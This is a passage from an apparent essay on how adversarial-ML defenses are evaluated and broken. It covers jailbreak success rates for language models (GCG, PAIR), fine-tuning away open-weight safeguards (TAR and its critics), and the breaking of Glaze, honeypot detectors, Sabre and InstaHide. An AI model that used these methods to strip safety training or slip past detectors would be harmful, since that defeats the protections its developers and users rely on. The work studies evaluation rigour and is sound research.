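Which figure matters depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the company running the model closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. Someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying, and has a 99% chance of succeeding within 228 tries.

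The 87% also depends on the tries being independent. If the attack always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, 100 tries at a request are no more likely to succeed than one. In practice some requests are probably easier than others, so the figure lies somewhere between 2% and 87%, and nobody can work out where from the 2% alone. An attacker who learns from each failure might do better than 87%. The simplest way to avoid the argument is to publish the success rate for several numbers of tries, so that readers can choose the one that fits their situation.

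This happened in the 2024 contest to extract a secret from language models. Only about 4% of the conversations extracted a secret, but all 44 defenses leaked at least once.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, complain that researchers don't compare attacks at consistent budgets. Some use a "many-trial" success rate, which counts an attack as successful if any of the prompts it tried worked. Attacks also need very different amounts of computation. GCG, a popular algorithm that searches for a string of text to add to a request, runs the model forward 256,000 times with its default settings. PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, needs at most 60 answers from its target, or about 60,000 forward runs including those of the attacking model. A defender could reasonably care more about an attack that needs 60 answers than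 about one that needs hundreds of thousands of runs, even if the second has a higher success rate.

### Deciding whether a language model did something harmful

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers have moved on to harder problems without solving the easy ones, and they fear that another decade of work may produce little progress. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defenses.

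Researchers disagree about what counts as a break partly because the norm bound used for images has no equivalent for text. They adopted the bound because an image classifier's correct answer depends on its input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the answer but isn't an attack, so they required the altered picture to stay close to the original. A language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the user types, so researchers usually allow any input. But some inputs don't seem to count. A user who types out a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output without revealing a meaningful weakness.

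Harm has no formal definition either. Researchers usually ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that works on the target can also cause the judge to label a harmful answer safe, so a success is counted as a failure. A defender can also use the judge as a filter, blocking every answer it labels unsafe. Because the same judge then scores the defense, the defense gets a perfect score even if harmful answers get through. Human judges don't fully solve the problem, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

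A jailbroken model can also comply with a harmful request but give an answer that isn't much use. SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, has proposed measuring the "jailbreak tax", which is how much ability a model loses when jailbroken, and found that many attacks cause a large loss. A defender could use this to argue that a jailbreak with a high success rate does little damage.

Beyer and colleagues examined how far the numbers themselves can be trusted. Their main findings concern the size of the test sets and the details of the code:

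- Most collections of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some researchers have used as few as 40. If 75 attacks out of 150 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.
- Beyer and his co-authors ran GCG against one model with several reasonable versions of the code. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on such things as how they formatted the conversation and how precisely the computer stored the model's weights. Without a system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it was 47%.
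- Mishandling a single invisible space character can lower the success rate by 28%.
- Widely used attack programs sometimes produce strings containing special markers that a chat user couldn't enter. These attacks lie outside the threat model, though nothing in the reported success rate reveals it.
- AdvBench, a popular test set, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Some developers may be happy for their models to answer them.

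Noise on this scale rarely changes the conclusion that a defense has failed badly, but it matters when an improvement is small. If attacks succeed on 50% of 150 prompts against one defense and on 40% of a different 150 prompts against another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Attacks on commercial models are also hard to reproduce. Owners update these models without announcing it, and often patch them against a specific attack soon after someone reports it. Rando and colleagues accept that this is good for users. But an outsider who repeats the attack and fails can't tell whether the original report was wrong or the system has changed. The owner can truthfully say that the attack doesn't work on the current model, and critics have no frozen version of the defense to test instead.

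### A tool for artists and the first attack on it

A long dispute about a tool for artists has involved nearly all of these objections. People can take a general image generator, train it further (fine-tune it) on a few pictures by one artist, and have it produce new pictures in that artist's style. Researchers call this style mimicry, and many artists fear they will lose customers because of it.

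Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago designed to prevent this, adds small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The roles are the reverse of those in the panda example, since here the adversarial perturbation protects its author. For an artwork $x$, Glaze looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|E(x+\delta)-E(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,x)<p .$$

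$\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork $x$ redone in a very different style $T$, and $E$ is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into an internal description. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to people, and $p$ is the largest difference allowed. A person still sees a realistic charcoal portrait, but a generator fine-tuned on it might learn a style closer to Jackson Pollock's.

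The Glaze team worked closely with artists, surveying over 1,000 of them before building the tool. More than 90% of the artists who saw the results were willing to use it, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*. VentureBeat's *Glaze 2 new version of anti AI scraping tool for artists launches* gives the original paper's success rates as over 92% in typical conditions and 85% against countermeasures. The Glaze Project's website says that the tool is not a permanent solution and that it works less well for styles the generator already knows, such as Van Gogh's. The tool is free, but the team keeps the code private to make adaptive attacks harder, whereas security research usually assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works.

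In 2023 Bochuan Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, a method for removing the protection. They had noticed that an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, changes Glazed pictures more than ordinary ones. IMPRESS adds further small changes to reduce this difference, in the hope of restoring the original description of the picture.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objects that Cao's group mainly tested famous dead painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom the generator could imitate anyway. When the Glaze team ran the attackers' code on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations had obvious flaws, as did imitations of two historical painters with smooth styles. IMPRESS also blurred pictures that had never been Glazed.

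The Glaze team also rejected the attackers' measure of success. Cao's group had used an automatic classifier to check whether each imitation belonged to the right genre, but a painting can be recognizably cubist and still be terrible. The Glaze team had used the same measure itself but dropped it with version 1.1 in October 2023.

These objections were reasonable, although they were supported only by example pictures from a few artists, not measured success rates. The reply also left attackers with few ways to show that an attack had succeeded. Shan and colleagues rejected the automatic measure, and they thought that ordinary people recruited online often lacked the expertise to judge mimicry and that hiring professional artists could be prohibitively expensive.

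### The attack from Zurich

Hönig, Rando and colleagues designed the study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) with those objections in mind. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. They assumed a forger who could download only protected pictures but could process them in any way before fine-tuning a generator on them. They counted an imitation as successful if a human observer would say it had the artist's style.

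Their best method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through an existing program that enlarges and cleans up pictures. The Glaze team had already considered a similar attack, which compressed the picture instead of adding noise, and claimed that Glaze resisted it. But the enlarging program magnifies the flaws that compression causes, whereas its designers had trained it to remove noise.

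For every combination of tool and method, the attackers generated pictures from ten descriptions per artist. They showed each picture to five people next to one from a generator fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work, and asked which was higher quality and which better matched the artist's style. People would choose the attackers' picture 50% of the time if the protection made no difference, and about 0% of the time if it worked perfectly.

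| Tool | Question | No countermeasure | Noisy Upscaling | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Quality | 22.2% | 39.4% | 56.6% |
| Glaze | Style | 30.8% | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| Mist | Quality | 9.0% | 42.8% | 62.0% |
| Mist | Style | 19.4% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Quality | 11.6% | 45.0% | 56.6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Style | 21.8% | 44.0% | 52.4% |

Noisy Upscaling removed most of the protection. The last column has nearly the same budget problem as before, because the forger tries four methods and keeps the best picture, while the generator trained on unprotected art is used only once. The comparison is realistic because real forgers can do the same, but figures above 50% don't mean that protected art is easier to copy. Noisy Upscaling worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS.

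Glaze protected pictures less well than its designers had claimed, even when the forger used no countermeasure. In the designers' evaluation, mimicry had succeeded on 6% of protected pictures and failed on 4% of unprotected ones. A judge should prefer an imitation of protected pictures to an imitation of unprotected ones only if the first succeeded or the second failed, so judges in this study should have preferred it at most 10% of the time. They preferred it 22% of the time for quality and 31% of the time for style.

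After discussing this with the Glaze team, the attackers traced the gap to small differences between the two groups' fine-tuning programs. The Glaze team's program produced worse imitations even from unprotected art, perhaps because it used an older version of the generator than the one named in the Glaze paper. Each side could say that the other had tested the wrong program. The attackers have the stronger argument, since they used a standard program and an artist can't choose which one a forger will use.

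The study has weaknesses, and Hönig and colleagues acknowledge most of them. The judges were not artists, and most of the artists the attackers approached were reluctant to take part in research that might discredit a protective tool. The attackers argue that laypeople buy art too, so an imitation that convinces them can hurt an artist's business. Protection also varied a lot between artists. For one contemporary artist, people preferred the quality of the forger's picture only 12% of the time after Noisy Upscaling, compared with 56% for Edward Hopper. But the generator also imitated the contemporary artist's unprotected work poorly.

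### What the Glaze team conceded and what it disputed

The attackers showed their results to the designers of all three tools before publishing. Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist came out after the user study, so the attackers tested those too and reported that Noisy Upscaling still worked.

The Glaze Project thanked the researchers behind the Noisy Upscaling attack for rigorous testing and responsible disclosure. It confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and prepared a version 2.1 with extra resistance. But it objected that Noisy Upscaling often seriously damages the picture, especially faces, textures and high-contrast work. It compared the method to firing many small pellets at an image and letting a generator fill in the holes. An attacker who removes more of Glaze this way also removes more of the style the generator is supposed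 to learn.

The team had based this objection on its own version of the attack. After the attackers shared their code, the team updated its reply to acknowledge that the attackers' code produced better images. Both sides also agree that the effect varies widely between artists, so little of the factual dispute about version 1 remains.

Much less is known about the newer versions of Glaze. The attackers tested Glaze 2.0 on one artist, who works in a cartoon style. They had a good reason to choose him, because the Glaze team had promised better protection for that kind of art in the 2.0 release notes. But the team considers smooth, flat styles the most vulnerable to the attack, so success with a cartoonist is weak evidence that the attack works on oil paintings. The team's evidence for version 2.1 consisted of sample pictures. Neither side presented a user study of the newer versions.

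Three of the four attackers worked at ETH Zurich, where SPY Lab is based. The lab then criticized the tool's designers in a blog post called "Glazing over security", published on 27 June 2024. According to the blog's summary, the post discusses how the designers' actions "may not be in the best interest of their users", a complaint that measuring style could not settle.

Artists still wanted Glaze despite the publicity. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* describes a surge in demand that June. The team was struggling with hundreds of requests a day for the web version, and people waited weeks or months for access.

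### LightShed and its successors

Glaze has a sister tool, NightShade, which is meant to spoil a generator's training by making it associate a style with unrelated ideas. Anyone can run either tool on a picture, so attackers can produce as many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures as they like. The next attack, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), used protected examples to train a model that recognizes the added pattern and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of NightShade's pictures without flagging any clean ones. These figures apply only to NightShade, but a single LightShed model could recognize pictures from several tools.

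The Glaze Project had said that its changes are different for each picture, so an attacker who doesn't know exactly where to look will struggle to undo them. Foerster and colleagues cast doubt on this claim when they found enough in common between protected pictures for a program to learn the pattern.

The LightShed researchers presented the work as help for artists. One of them told the University of Cambridge that they saw it as "a chance to co-evolve defenses" and wanted to collaborate with others in the field. They release their code only on request and only for research, according to the LightShed project page. But their conclusion in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), that the tools "offer only a false sense of protection", was as blunt as the one from Zurich.

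Removing the protection has since become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove it, sometimes better than attacks trained on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures. Larger and more advanced models worked better, so the problem will probably get worse even if nobody designs a new attack. The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* still offers Glaze, now at version 2.2.

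### Whether imperfect protection is worth offering

In its reply to the Zurich attack, the Glaze team described a "Key Difference of Opinion". It understood the attackers to be arguing that nobody should release a protective tool that someone might later break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team disagreed, noting that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful though imperfect. It argued that artists suffer real harm every day, and that a tool can help them even if it eventually fails.

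This slightly overstates the attackers' position. They argued that artists who wrongly believe they are safe may publish work they would otherwise have held back, so a widely publicized tool needs exceptionally strong evidence behind it. They did not say that every imperfect tool does harm.

The comparison with spam filters is also weaker than it looks, because the owner of a spam filter can update it before the next message arrives, but nobody can add protection to a picture that a forger has already downloaded. Artists can treat their pictures again with a new version of Glaze, but old copies may survive in archives. The Glaze Project acknowledges on its website that a future attack could expose previously protected art.

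A simple model helps to separate the facts from the values. Suppose an artist gains $b$ by posting a picture and loses $h$ if someone imitates it, which happens with probability $q$. Posting is worthwhile when $b>qh$, or

$$q<\frac{b}{h}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 50% without protection, and artists believe the tool reduces it to 5% when it only reduces it to 40%. An artist for whom $b/h$ is 60% would have posted anyway, and is better off with the tool. An artist for whom $b/h$ is 10% would have kept the picture offline, but she posts it because she believes the tool protects her, and she is worse off.

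Whether a weak tool helps artists overall is an empirical question. It depends on how many artists would post their work anyway, how many post only because they trust the tool, and how well they understand the risk. The University of Chicago's researchers found that most of the artists they talked to had already taken some action against image generators, and that some had begun taking their work down, which suggests that the second group exists. Neither side offered data on how many artists post more because of Glaze. If the tool's designers describe its limits accurately and artists believe them, the second group won't post and the harm disappears.

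Even with those data, people could disagree about how to weigh a small benefit for many artists against a large loss for a few, and about who should decide. The Glaze team thinks that artists understand they are in a continuing battle and can judge for themselves. The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that she would keep using Glaze and NightShade for as long as she can, and called them "the best solution we have now". A better attack wouldn't necessarily change her mind, since she has not claimed that the tools are secure.

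### Safeguards that an attacker can train away

Some companies let anyone download their language models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An attacker can fine-tune such an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Existing safeguards usually disappear after a few steps of this training.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a defense called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. They tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including some they had added after those attacks broke earlier versions of the defense. The safeguards held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

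Tamirisa and colleagues define their threat model more explicitly than many. The attacker can change the weights freely but has limited computing power, enough for something like 500 steps of fine-tuning. The threat model excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which change only the model's input. It also assumes that nobody will spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards instead.

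These two limits are far apart. If a critic removes the safeguards in 5,000 steps, the defenders can say this is ten times the number they had in mind. The critic can answer that it is still a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model. Both statements would fit the published threat model.

Excluding jailbreaks can be challenged on similar grounds. Someone who has downloaded a model can alter both its weights and its input. Rando and colleagues write that this combination can break many recently proposed defenses, citing a 2024 critique by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A defender who claimed resistance only to fine-tuning can fairly say that the combination falls outside that claim. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know everything that people who download it can do, including attacks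 the defender excluded.

Tamirisa and colleagues thank Qi, Wei, Carlini and two of their coauthors on the critique for discussions, but the two sides published separately. The argument has continued, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) supports the critics' position.

*TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in this area, because researchers use different attacks, threat models and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine tampering attacks to 21 models. Shared tests should make safeguards easier to compare, although, as with AutoAttack, a safeguard that passes may still fail against an attack the tests don't include.

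### Which disputes agreed definitions could settle

Most arguments about budgets and versions would disappear if both sides wrote down a few test conditions first. For a tamper-resistance claim, they could state the maximum number of fine-tuning steps, the amount of data, and whether the attacker may also change the prompt. For a jailbreak claim, they could state the number of tries and what happens to an attacker after a failed one. Owners of commercial models could keep a frozen copy available for critics to test.

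Agreement on what counts as success is harder to reach but possible. The Glaze team and its attackers were in effect negotiating a test through their publications. The team objected to tests that used dead painters and automatic measures, so the next attackers used living artists and human judges. The team then objected to the quality of the pictures, and the attackers sent their code. If the two groups had agreed on the artists, the range of styles, the judges and the version before anyone ran the experiment, they could have had one set of figures for Glaze 2.0 instead of two collections of examples.

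For language models, the usual solution is to narrow the claim until a successful attack is obvious, as the contest organizers did with a six-character secret and Anthropic did with its fixed list of forbidden questions. A narrower claim is easier to refute, but it may leave out what people care about. Simon Willison, for example, complained that Anthropic's contest ignored partial jailbreaks. Deciding which harms to include in a definition is partly a question of values.

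Other disagreements would remain under any definition. Two people can accept that a safeguard holds for 500 steps of fine-tuning and fails at 5,000. One may support releasing the model because the safeguard stops casual misuse, while the other opposes it because a determined group could still remove it. They may disagree about how many such groups exist, which is a factual matter, but also about how much risk the public should bear for the benefits of an open model. An attacker can measure how many steps it takes to remove the safeguard, but that measurement doesn't determine how many steps are enough.

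## What defense authors do after a break, and what an agreed protocol would change

Even when everyone agrees that an attack counts, the defenders must still decide whether to concede, stay silent, amend the defense, or rebut the attack. One reply can do several of these, as the Glaze team's reply to the Zurich attack did.

Attackers who work alone hear defense authors' responses only at the end. They lose something by this if the responses usually add knowledge, but have little reason to wait for them if they mostly cause delay.

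### Twelve acknowledgments and one silence

The best available count comes from a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who contacted thirteen groups before submitting it. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not answer.

Because the attackers reported on every defense they had chosen, they did not select defenders who were likely to concede. In psychology, by contrast, only about a third of participants in adversarial collaborations said that anyone's beliefs had shifted. But the twelve groups conceded much less than a psychologist who gives up a theory. They agreed only that certain images fooled a certain model, which they could check themselves. Tramèr's team had also made conceding easier by declining to call the ideas behind the defenses worthless.

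The attackers gave the count in one sentence and did not publish the replies, so readers can't tell how many groups ran the adversarial examples and how many accepted the break without checking. Readers also can't tell whether anyone corrected a published paper or tried to repair a defense. An author can acknowledge a break by email and leave the original figure in print, where other researchers will keep finding it. The group that didn't reply may have disagreed, or may not have seen the message.

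The count is mildly discouraging evidence about what responses contribute. Twelve acknowledgments made the attackers' results more credible, but there is no sign that they changed those results.

### Why attackers give advance notice

Tramèr and colleagues described their messages as in the spirit of responsible disclosure. In this computer security custom, a researcher who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes after a deadline. Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, compare this with never publishing, which lets the company ignore the report, and with publishing at once, which forces the company to act but lets criminals exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

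Koch and his co-authors sampled 23 security papers from 2018 to 2025 whose authors had looked for vulnerabilities. In 16 of them, the authors reported notifying everyone responsible, and in one, only some. In two of the remaining six, the authors explained why they had not. One said a newer version of the software had already fixed the flaws, and the other said the affected parties were anonymous. Only four of 19 papers on privacy violations reported full disclosure.

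Security researchers follow this custom even where nobody requires it. Koch and colleagues read calls for papers from ten leading conferences, and most set no specific disclosure requirement. But their sample of papers is small, and they found it through keyword searches. The papers are about flaws in software and other systems, so the sample can't show how often people who break research defenses warn the authors first.

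The usual reason for disclosure applies only weakly to those defenses. Security researchers assume that someone will exploit any flaw left unfixed, but hardly anyone relies on a newly published image classifier. Glaze was an exception because artists were using it. For most defenses, advance notice is mainly useful as a check on the attack, because the defenders know their own code best and are highly motivated to find a mistake.

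Advance notice could also lead defenders to count on a free and private test by an expert instead of preventing problems themselves. Koch and colleagues have a similar worry about privacy research. If researchers always had to report privacy problems, companies might wait for the reports instead of preventing the problems.

The custom places duties only on the person who finds the flaw. None of the sampled security papers describes any step beyond sending the report to make sure the recipient fixed the problem. A defender who receives a break is likewise free to ignore it or answer with a new version of the defense.

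### The honeypots defense

Amending a paper after a break worked about as well as it can in one 2020 case, in which the defenders received the attack before their paper was final. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposed luring attackers instead of blocking them. The defenders trained a classifier to give a particular wrong label whenever an image contained a chosen pattern, such as five small squares. They called the pattern a trapdoor. An attack algorithm that searches for the easiest way to produce that label tends to find the trapdoor, and the resulting image causes recognizable activity inside the network.

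Let $h(x)$ be the list of values in one of the network's inner layers when it processes image $x$, and let $\phi$ be the average list for images that contain the trapdoor. The defense rejects $x$ if the two lists are too similar:

$$\frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|}>\tau .$$

The threshold $\tau$ determines how many ordinary images the defense rejects by mistake. With $\tau$ set to reject 5% of ordinary images and a trapdoor for every label, the defense caught at least 94% of adversarial images from each of six standard attacks.

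After a leading security conference had accepted the paper, Carlini offered to test the defense, and the defenders gave him early access to the code. He broke the basic version in two and a half hours (Carlini, 2020, *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*).

An attack on this defense has to make the classifier wrong without triggering the detector. The obvious approach is to combine the two goals into one weighted score and optimize that score. The defenders had tried this and failed. Carlini succeeded with the same formula and could not explain the difference. He measured success by the chance that the detector would score a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The defenders had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and Carlini's first attempt reduced this to 0.46.

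His second attempt reduced it to 0.02. While the classifier still gave the right label, the attack took a step towards a wrong one. Once the label was wrong, it took a step to evade the detector. These steps often pointed in opposite directions, so each undid some of the progress of the other. Carlini therefore removed the part of the first step that affected the detector. If $g_x$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss and $g_d$ is the gradient of the similarity score, the corrected direction is

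$$g=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d .$$

Multiplying out gives $g\cdot g_d=0$. A small enough step along $g$ makes the classifier more wrong and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

Shan and colleagues added a section to their paper in which they credit Carlini and describe two of his attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the trapdoor's signature $\phi$. In the second, the attacker estimates the signature by running an ordinary attack on many images and looking at what the results have in common. The first attack evaded the basic defense almost 90% of the time on a classifier of handwritten digits.

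The defenders then tried two changes. They compared only a random 5% of the values in the signature, a selection they could change at any moment. This lowered the first attack's success rate to 40%. They also planted several trapdoors for each label, which helped only slightly. With both changes, the second attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. The defenders called these results preliminary, wrote that time had been short, and concluded that the defense had significant vulnerabilities.

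Anyone who read the conference paper therefore learned about the defense, the break and the attempted repair together. Carlini accordingly claimed to have broken only the baseline version, and left the amended one as an open question.

Attackers had largely answered that question by June 2021. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), including Carlini, generalized his procedure in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 8/255, they fooled both the classifier and the detector 100% of the time when the detector was set to reject 5% of ordinary images. They still succeeded 92% of the time when it was set to reject half of ordinary images, which would make it useless in practice. The defenders confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector.

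Bryniarski and colleagues describe the random selection of values as part of the defense they attacked. They don't give the share of values compared, so they may not have broken the exact version that had held Carlini's attacks to 40%. But the amendment probably delayed a successful attack by well under a year.

The exchange was still useful, because the same method also defeated three other detectors that nobody had broken before. Carlini had written that breaks which amount to applying gradient descent yield few general lessons, but this one yielded more than he expected. The lesson came from the attack, while the amendment mainly showed that extra trapdoors don't help much.

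### Sabre, version by version

The dispute over Sabre shows amendment at its worst. The Sabre paper, accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, claimed strong robustness on several image datasets. Some of the reported numbers were impossible, including one that the gray-image bound rules out, so Carlini looked at the code.

The evaluation code for the first version of Sabre replaced one of the defense's steps with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. Attackers use this approximation on steps that mask the gradient, but it was wrong for this step and misdirected the attack. Carlini edited one line to remove it, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

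The authors replied that their released code was incomplete, and released a new version. It contained a component that the paper had not described, which rounded values to the nearest tenth or whole number, depending on ε. Attacking a defense that rounds values does require the gradient substitution, but this time the evaluation code left it out. Carlini again edited one line, this time to add the substitution, and broke the defense a second time.

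**Third version.** Carlini sent the authors this attack around late March 2024. They replied that their repair was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. He asked for the code, a description of the change, or the place in the paper that mentioned it. He emailed them six times over six weeks and received none of these. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but several more exchanges did not resolve the issue.

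Carlini published his attack paper and a blog post on 6 May, two weeks before the conference, although several people he respected had tried to talk him out of it. In late May the authors sent him the new code, which changed about 300 lines, again including changes the paper did not document. Carlini disabled one line and broke the defense. He wrote that he was tired of the whole saga and that there was "nothing new to learn from this third break".

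**Fourth version.** The authors changed the code once more, and Carlini broke that version too. Carlini last revised his attack paper on 1 July.

Sabre's authors do not seem to have published a reply, so this account of their response comes from Carlini. They argued that the missing details were not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. Both points are reasonable in general. Researchers often introduce mistakes when they tidy up code for release, and Carlini accepts that this is forgivable. Sabre's authors eventually gave him the code he had asked for.

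But the two parts of their answer are hard to reconcile. Sabre did not work without the new component, so it is hard to call the component a minor detail, and the paper should have described it. A detail can be essential for good results without being part of the central idea, as training settings often are. A summary of the method could leave out such a detail, but the paper still needed to make clear which defense its security claim was about.

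The amendments taught other researchers very little. Carlini defeated the first three versions by changing one line each time, and at least two of them had the same fault, a gradient substitution in the wrong place. The delay meant that for six weeks nobody outside the team could test the version that supposedly worked. Without a limit on amendments, defenders can always point to a latest version that nobody has broken yet.

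The honeypots authors also amended their defense after a break, but they described the changes in their paper, tested the amended version against the successful attack, and reported how often the attack still worked.

### A rebuttal that corrected the attackers

In the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere", the defender, Fort, was right about a serious error in the attack. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that he tried to reproduce the attack with his own program, which tracked the size of every change, and got inconsistent results. He then examined the attackers' code in a private repository and traced the problem to the way they restarted the attack.

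Each round of the attack kept its changes within 8/255, but measured them from the image that the previous round had produced instead of from the original. After $n$ rounds, the total change could therefore reach

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{8n}{255}.$$

When Fort ran the code, he measured perturbations of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. From the sixteenth round on, the attack could in principle have turned any picture solid gray, which no defense can withstand.

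Jie Zhang, the attack paper's first author, quickly agreed with Fort's diagnosis in an email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake" and apologized.

The correction changed the size of the result more than its direction. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-100.

| Evaluation | Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
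| AutoAttack | Trained with the defenders' public code | 47.9% |
| Attackers' first report, with the bug | Trained with the defenders' public code | 0.3% |
| Attackers' corrected report | Trained with the defenders' public code | 14% |
| Fort's own adaptive attack | A stronger model using all 54 inner layers | More than 20% |

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the attackers' report, also includes results for each stage of the attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 had already fallen to 12.5% before the restarts, close to the corrected figure, so the bug seems to have mattered mainly in the last stage.

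Fort maintained that the defense kept "non-trivial" robustness, significantly higher than the attackers had first reported. His figure was preliminary and came from a different model. He said the attackers' model was based on a quick demonstration. The attackers had used it because the larger models and their training code were not public. Both choices of model were defensible, but the last two rows of the table don't show who was right about either model. If the true figure for Fort's model is only a little above 20%, it is less than half of the 48% he and Lakshminarayanan had claimed on this dataset.

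Fort also made a new argument, suggesting that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see, so a model that changes its answer in those cases is not making a mistake. He showed a lecture audience pictures of a house that the attack had turned into a "road" and the sea that it had turned into a "mountain". Given a short list of possible labels, the audience mostly agreed with the model.

Two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence, but the idea is testable, and it fits the earlier estimate that wrong labels cap the useful score on CIFAR-10 at about 90%. The limit may be lower on CIFAR-100, where many classes resemble each other, but it would have to be far lower to explain a robust accuracy of 14%.

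Fort's reply added more knowledge than any of the Sabre amendments. It corrected a published number, identified the faulty code, and raised a question others can investigate. He could write it because the attackers let him see their program. In their corrected report, the attackers advise others to check adversarial examples with a separate script.

### A contest with no agreed meaning

In a privacy dispute over InstaHide, the two sides shared a test but had not agreed on what it would prove. InstaHide disguises private images so that someone else can train a model on them. It mixes each image with several others and alters the result until a person can't recognize anything in it. Its designers conjectured that recovering the images could take on the order of $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of public images available for mixing and $k$ is the number of images in each mixture. With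 100 million public images and mixtures of six, that is $10^{32}$ steps.

The designers invited people to prove them wrong. They took 100 private images, encoded each one 50 times, and published the 5,000 results. In *InstaHide Challenge*, the contest's GitHub page, they explain how they would score each recovered image and thank Carlini for helpful discussions. Carlini and several colleagues then solved the challenge, reporting in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) that they recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. They trained a neural network to recognize which encodings contained the same private image, which let them avoid the search that the designers had expected to take so much computation.

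According to Carlini, in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize*, the designers replied that they had never intended InstaHide to be bullet-proof, so it was no surprise that someone could solve the challenge. He accused them of moving the goalposts. Carlini is not a neutral source, as the title of his post shows, but a challenge doesn't test much if its designers are unsurprised when someone solves it.

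A better objection came from one of the designers, who said the attack works much less well if each image has only about ten encodings instead of 50. This is a specific limit that other researchers can test. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* examines a different limit. It reports that the attack fails if the user first applies data augmentation (routine changes such as cropping or flipping an image), then presents a new attack that recovers private images anyway. Amending the honeypots had likewise stopped the first attack but not the next one.

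The 2001 protocol from psychology asks both sides to say beforehand how they would interpret an unwelcome result, which would have covered the missing point. The designers could have written either that a solution would refute their conjecture or that it would only show that 50 encodings were too many.

### Sabre under an agreed protocol

What follows is a thought experiment. Nobody offered Sabre's authors these terms, and they might have refused them. Suppose that they and Carlini had agreed on the following before he attacked anything:

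1. The defenders give an arbiter their complete code and a trained CIFAR-10 model, with a written description of every component. Nobody may change this frozen defense during a test.
2. Carlini may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The arbiter chooses 1,000 test images, measures every change with a separate program, and runs the altered images through the frozen defense.
3. Both sides record their predictions. The defenders expect a robust accuracy of 80%, and Carlini expects less than 10%. They agree that anything below 40% refutes the claim.
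4. Carlini has 30 days for his attack. The defenders then have 30 days to submit one amendment, with a description, and he has 30 days to attack that. The arbiter publishes the result with whichever side is willing.

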